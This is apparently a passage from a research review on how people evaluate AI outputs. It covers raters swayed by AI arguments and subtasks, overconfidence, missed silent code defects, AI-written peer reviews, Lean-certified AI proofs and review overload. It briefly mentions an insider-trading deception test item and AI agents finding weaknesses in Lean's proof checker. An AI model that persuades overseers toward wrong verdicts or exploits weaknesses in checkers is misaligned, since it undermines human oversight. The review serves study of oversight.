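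The effect on overall accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised it by more than 30 points on a dataset about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, with answers drawn from legislation and medical sources. Unaided raters did badly there and both models did much better, so following the AI helped. But candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. The assistant could not search the web, and its suggestions may have drawn people away from finding the answer themselves.

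### Passing over the right answer

Raters seldom picked the right answer from the list when Sonnet's first choice was wrong, although offering alternatives should make that choice easier to reject. Among those who chose a listed answer, 11% picked the right one on the deception task and 16% on the task about users' preferences. Raters could not see which answer was Sonnet's first choice, so its arguments probably persuaded them.

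In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. The reference answer was "not deceptive", because the report disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters agreed. All three raters who read Sonnet's arguments for both answers chose "deceptive". They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have followed the stronger-sounding argument despite their doubts.

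Subtasks misled raters in a different way. One item asked which of two nearly identical chatbot replies a user had preferred. Gemini generated a question about whether the first reply contained an irrelevant reference, filled in "yes", and marked the second reply as better overall. All three raters who had this help chose the second reply, although all three unaided raters had chosen the first. The AI both chose and answered the questions that the rater appears to be working through. On the dataset about cultural facts, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them.

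AI help can also lead people to mistakes the AI did not make. The answer to one question was a Danish film director whose birth year was a set number of years after those of two other people. Gemini got the final answer right itself, but it gave each of three raters a different starting fact, and each ended up with a different wrong director.

### Could the raters have been different people?

Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, compared with 21 who had candidate answers and 43 who had subtasks. If those 11 were unusually careful, the help would look worse than it was.

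Differences in ability can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. A weaker group should do worse whether the AI is right or wrong. The assisted groups did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as people would if they were following the AI.

Two other weaknesses affect the size of the loss. The AI answers used for comparison came from separate runs of the models, sometimes with web search, so they weren't always the advice the rater saw. Some reference labels may also be wrong, since the team accepted datasets whose labels were as little as 90% accurate. When a label is wrong and the AI is right, a rater who agrees with the AI is counted as missing an error.

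The team also nearly drew false conclusions from its data. At first, the unaided group had about seven ratings per item on one dataset and the assisted groups had about three, which made the unaided group's majority vote look better than it should have. On another dataset, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. That error had produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. Anyone comparing assisted and unaided raters could make the same mistakes, because the two groups use different screens.

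Xu and colleagues found no such loss in an earlier experiment. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, but only on the items where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance, so the help did little to help people catch the model's mistakes. It may have done no harm because unaided people got most of these items wrong.

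### More confidence in wrong answers

A rater who doubts a verdict can pass the item to a specialist, but AI help seems to make people less likely to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the AI would invent its answers, which were almost always wrong.

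In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, in addition to answering questions they would have declined. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

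These participants had little reason to expect the AI to be nearly always wrong. Trusting a chatbot on a film question, for a base payment of 30 pence, is reasonable if chatbots are usually right. Evaluators, unlike these participants, are paid to doubt the AI. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

Checking the AI's answer does not always make people doubt it again. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 difficult questions on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated which of two answers was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes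 and estimated again.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. One person wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Some of the increase in confidence could be reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, finding nothing against its answer should raise confidence to about 79%. People go wrong if they overestimate how likely their search was to expose a wrong answer. The experiment also had no group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't show how much of the problem came from seeing that answer.

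Half the participants received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research, but these did not help. Final accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Legal, medical and language experts later reviewed the guidance for the items GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

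Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the MMLU conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. Participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. This suggests that many of them relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy improves the joint score without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. But harder questions probably take more messages anyway, so the difference is only weak evidence that participants did this.

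### Programmers who missed silent defects

Confidence was just as poor a guide when people could test the AI's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

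Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those they only repeated a supplied example or asked the agent to review its own code. One program was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant.

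Programming skill seems to matter. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Learning to program may therefore help people evaluate code more than learning to use AI agents, but the study did not train anyone in either.

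Participants also improved during the session. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw how their solutions had done, and fixed 51% in the remaining tasks. They were no more likely to do extra checks after the feedback, but were better at recognising a defect. Their confidence hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

It is unclear how much they had learned. Everyone received the feedback, so the gain could have come from practice alone. Some people had also become suspicious, and one said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Suspicion may fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, people fixed 12 out of 24, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed only one out of 11. Six people contributed to the second figure, so this needs a larger test. If it holds up, planted errors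 might keep raters alert, but a developer would have to use them often.

### Agreement with the AI

Employers often judge raters by how closely they agree with each other, especially when nobody knows the right answer. If all the raters see the same AI advice, agreement can rise whether or not the advice is good. Suppose the correct score for an essay is 3 out of 5, and three raters give it 2, 3 and 4. An AI suggests 5, and each rater moves halfway towards it, to 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores halves, but the average error rises from 0.67 to 1.

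In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Agreement among the raters rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their scores also became more accurate, with the average distance from the reference score falling from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

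But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments first. An AI that influences both the raters and the reference will bring their scores closer even where it is wrong. When Dong and colleagues used references built only from the raters' original scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. Those references have the opposite bias, because each rater's first score helped set them and so looks more accurate than it was. The true gain is therefore uncertain. Some of it may have come from scoring the videos a second time, since no group did so without AI.

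The rise in agreement is evidence only that the raters' judgments became more alike, as the essay example shows. Dong and colleagues, however, regard it as separate evidence that the AI helped, since it does not depend on the reference scores.

The AI caught some errors that the raters had missed. For example, one video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, and all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. But the raters often missed the AI's own mistakes. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and raters disagreed with 44% of these changed scores and 10% of the correct ones.

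### Judging before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to have people record a verdict before they see the AI's. The raters in Dong and colleagues' study did this, and they changed their score only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error. This suggests that recording a verdict first can protect people from bad advice, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

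Recchia and colleagues' participants, laypeople facing questions about surgery and law, also gave an estimate first but still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. In a smaller experiment on the same topics, unaided people had been right only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is almost guessing has no good reason to stick to a first answer, so giving an estimate first probably works best for people who already have some skill.

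Even when people change their minds, their first verdict is useful if the developer keeps it. It records what they thought before the AI could influence them, and comparing it with their second verdict shows how often AI help leads them to abandon right answers. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this approach. They also suggest testing help that shows evidence without a verdict, the only form that clearly worked for Google DeepMind's less experienced raters.

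Showing people both sides of a question has had mixed results. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller experiment, in which 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. These people were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and their stated probabilities were further from the truth. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the result for wrong answers. People caught fewer errors when they saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which also came with arguments.

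### Paying for accuracy

Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment in three of their experiments. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the experiment in which a reminder of these terms appeared with every question.

| Group | Declined | Correct | Questions on which people asked the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | – |
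| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | – |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 5.3 of 6 |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 4.5 of 6 |

Payment made people consult the AI a little less and get more answers right, but it removed only a small part of the harm. People who had both the AI and the payments got about 76% of the questions wrong. By these averages, they would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, but they would have lost nothing if they had declined them all.

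Larger payments might work better, but the double pay that Google DeepMind offered its fact-checkers made no clear difference, and neither did a £6 bonus in Recchia and colleagues' smaller experiment. That bonus was indirect, because it depended on whether an AI could improve by imitating the participant's way of questioning it. People can try harder for more money and still not know which of the AI's answers to doubt.

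### Keeping some raters away from the AI

A developer could also collect human and AI verdicts separately and combine them afterwards. Shi and colleagues calculate the most this could achieve. Imagine a perfect selector that picks the right verdict whenever either the people or the AI have it:

> best possible accuracy = AI accuracy + share of items where people are right and the AI is wrong

With unaided raters and Sonnet, this gives 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. With raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, the second term falls to about 7.1% and the total to about 72.4%. Seeing Sonnet's answers therefore lowers potential accuracy by more than five points, even though the raters' own average hardly changed.

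People are also a better second opinion than another AI. The correlation in which answers they got right or wrong was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, but only 0.41 between unaided people and a model. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model. A rater may still be worth keeping after AI becomes more accurate than they are, as long as their mistakes differ from the AI's.

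Real selectors fell far short of this limit and on average did no better than the better single source. Most relied on confidence, but an AI can be consistently wrong. On dangerous robot plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people had judged correctly, so the selector kept Sonnet's verdict. Three of the selectors all missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the robot and deception tasks, compared with 3% or 4% on the other tasks.

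AI help can also make it harder to choose whose answer to use. Raters who worked with subtasks reported higher confidence, so a selector that compared confidence chose their answers more often. The combined system was half a point less accurate with these raters than with unaided ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

A simpler approach would be to have an expert review every item on which unaided raters and the AI disagree. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so experts would have to review at least 28% of them. They would still miss cases in which people and the AI made the same mistake. Leaving raters unaided need not slow the work down, because in Shi and colleagues' data, help often slowed people down a lot without making them more accurate.

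## Experts judging work at or above their own level

Sending disputed items to an expert helps only if the expert can tell who is right. AI systems match the best human forecasters and easily beat the best chess players, so in some fields the best available expert is no longer clearly better than the system under review.

### Hiring better evaluators

Developers can respond to outputs that are harder to judge by hiring better-qualified people. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test rather than their professional training. For HealthBench, its May 2025 test of AI medical advice, it recruited 262 physicians to help write the conversations and marking criteria.

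Hiring specialists is a form of selection, and each further round of searching tends to gain less. Suppose skill follows a normal curve and a perfect test identifies the best person in a random group:

| People tested | Expected skill of the best one, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Testing 100 people instead of 10 raises the expected ability of the best person found by about one standard deviation. Testing 10,000 instead of 1,000 raises it by about 0.6, but requires a hundred times as many extra tests. Real tests are imperfect, so the actual gains would be smaller. Selection also has a limit, because an employer can't hire anyone better than the best person in the world, while the models can keep improving.

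### Doctors correcting AI answers

HealthBench also tested whether physicians could improve on a model's answers. Some physicians answered health questions on their own, and others started from model answers. Those who started from answers by September 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from answers by April 2025 models did not.

The physicians may still have been able to spot medical errors despite this result. A model graded the replies against the physicians' criteria, which reward thoroughness, and doctors don't normally write long replies to chat messages. But the result suggests that, by those criteria, a developer would have gained little from paying doctors to rewrite the newer answers.

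Doctors may also change very little when they edit AI text. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors reviewed 144 AI-written answers to patients' questions and edited only 34. They made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but added content only 14 times. Cutting a wordy answer is easier than noticing what it leaves out. The other 110 answers may have been good enough to send, as the study suggests, or the answers may have shaped what the doctors thought mattered. One doctor worried that such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

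Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by using questions with known answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw a model's answer and the documents it cited, judged whether each document supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. According to the title, the model made the physicians more accurate but led them to rely on it when they should not have.

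The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question, including time to read the cited documents. The physicians also never found out whether the model's advice was right, so they had little chance to learn when to doubt it.

### When AI reviews the experts' papers

Peer reviewers routinely judge work at their own level. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared human reviews with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The 134 human reviews, covering 124 papers, came from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen academics to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

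Claude reviewed each paper twice, first with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no other tools, then with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was the main judge. It selected the topics relevant to each paper and compared the reviews on those topics. This way, a paper without figures would not lose marks for its figures.

King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and on every topic. The AI reviews contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors, who judged a sample without knowing who had written each review, also preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases.

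An AI judge may rate AI-written reviews higher because of their style. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the claims in each review against the paper, in case the AI's criticisms were fluent but unfounded. Both precautions are sensible, but neither can reveal a flaw in the paper that the reviewers and the judge all missed.

The human editors have the same limitation. An editor can easily see that a review is thorough and constructive, but must find the paper's worst mistake to know whether the review missed it. Papers with known errors would give editors an answer to check reviews against. Erz (2026) goes further and calls the study's methodology flawed in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*.

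The service also asks reviewers to help the author, not to decide whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, therefore sees the study as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, and argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor. An evaluator of AI outputs usually has to decide whether the work is good enough. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

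Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge each point in a review separately. By that method, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The result may be closer because the experts judged individual points, because the model was older, or because it was compared with the best human reviewer of each paper.

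### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematicians can be sure of a result without reading its proof if a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Reading it at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months.

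The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. They had checked four things:

- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
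- Every step of the proof is valid, according to several independently written checkers.

Computers did nearly all of this work, but people had to make sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how that can go wrong with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

> for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

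In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as a statement, though no valid proof of it can exist. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

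The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 extra lines. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

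People can also misunderstand which result a certificate covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

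The checking program must be reliable too. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding weaknesses in software, including Lean's own checker. In response, Lean's developers added more checkers in October. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the software used to build this checker could still cause errors, so the team also made a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

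On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof with only 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is also writing a human-readable account with AI help. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true well before anyone had finished a readable explanation of the proof.

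### Learning from a proof

Reading an AI's proof can take experts weeks. The results OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked an OpenAI model for the main properties of one construction, it had to piece them together from all over the paper.

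Moshkovitz spent nearly all of the next few weeks studying the proof closely. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that she worked with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and then gave a talk on the proof.

Experts understood another AI proof before its public announcement had spread far. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result rules out a large quantum speed-up for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis in 2009, admits to not yet understanding the proof, but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and other experts have gone through and understood it. Four researchers had already written an exposition.

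Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, these experts seem to have learned from a machine something that no person had taught them. So people at the top of a field can still improve. But several of the world's leading specialists needed weeks to absorb one proof, and OpenAI had released hundreds at once.

Many mathematicians think this kind of learning is the purpose of their work. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, who accept that AI can solve major open problems but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. According to a Chinese news report on the declaration, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), they see solving problems as a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and only a proxy for it. They argue that new ideas need years of talks, discussion and simplification before students can learn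 them, and that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts may leave no time for that.

The signatories also point out that students work on problems to develop the abilities they will need for research. Evaluators need these abilities too. A developer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the certificate, but someone still has to check 5,600 lines of definitions. If fewer people learn mathematics by struggling with it, fewer will be able to check those definitions.

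In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was too long for one person to absorb fully. Groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs together in the same way. That seems feasible for the most important results, though it does not shorten the time needed to interpret each one.

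### More work for each reviewer

Expert reviewers can fall behind even when they are able to judge each item. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added.

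The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. If each reviewer spends the same total time on reviews as before, the time available for each request is:

> new time per item = old time × (growth in reviewers ÷ growth in items) = old time × (1.5 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 0.48 × old time

A reviewer who used to have 30 minutes for each request would now have about 15. The requests also got longer. After the order to double output, the median AI-written request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other requests. A reviewer with 30 minutes for 41 lines has 44 seconds per line, while one with 14.5 minutes for 66 lines has 13 seconds.

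In practice, the company's reviewers did not spread their attention so evenly. The typical reviewer continued to write comments on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Applied to a starting volume of 1,000 requests, those percentages give:

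| Pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| With a written human comment | 390 | 650 |
| Without a written human comment | 610 | 2,450 |
| With no human review at all | 110 | 990 |

People therefore commented on more code in total, but the amount that no human had reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviewers covered much of it, and their share of requests rose from about 19% to 84%.

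Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. The researchers acknowledge that these measures can miss defects, breakdowns and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewing less may have done little harm, or the company may not have discovered the harm yet.

Public software projects show a weaker pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that people reviewed AI-written requests less often than other requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come mainly from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

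At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, training would have had to make each reviewer about twice as fast in little more than a year, without any loss of accuracy, for review to keep pace with output. Most of the training trials measured accuracy, and some methods that improved it, such as the lesson on AI-generated faces, made people slower.

### When checking is easier than producing

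People can often check an answer that they could not have found themselves. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer quick to verify. A Lean proof is also a certificate, but a computer has to check it. Anthropic wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Compiling the proof still required no new mathematical ideas.

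A certificate may exist for one verdict but not for its opposite. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but a handful of successful tests can't prove that it has none. Similarly, a reviewer can prove that a paper is wrong by pointing to a mistake, but a reviewer who finds no mistake may have missed one. Three of the papers in OpenAI's October release, all without Lean code, were retracted and removed from OpenAI's list of results after they turned out to contain a sign error.

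Without a certificate, an evaluator may have to go through the work line by line, and small chances of error add up. If an argument has 200 steps and a reader judges each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of judging every step correctly is:

> 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

When AI output is about as good as an expert's own work, checking it can take as long as doing the work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 patients. They rated the drafts about as good as their own reports and changed only about 8% of the content, but they did not report saving much time. They were responsible for the whole report, so they had to verify all of it to find the parts that needed changing. The evidence is limited, since the study had only three physicians and no timings.

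Developers can make some work easier to check by asking the model for a certificate, such as a proof with its theorem or an exact quotation with its factual claim. Each certificate covers only part of what the evaluator needs to know. A quotation shows that a source contains certain words, but not that the source is right, and a proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification describes what the customer wanted. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete specification for questions such as whether a treatment plan is wise, so a doctor still has to judge the plan itself.
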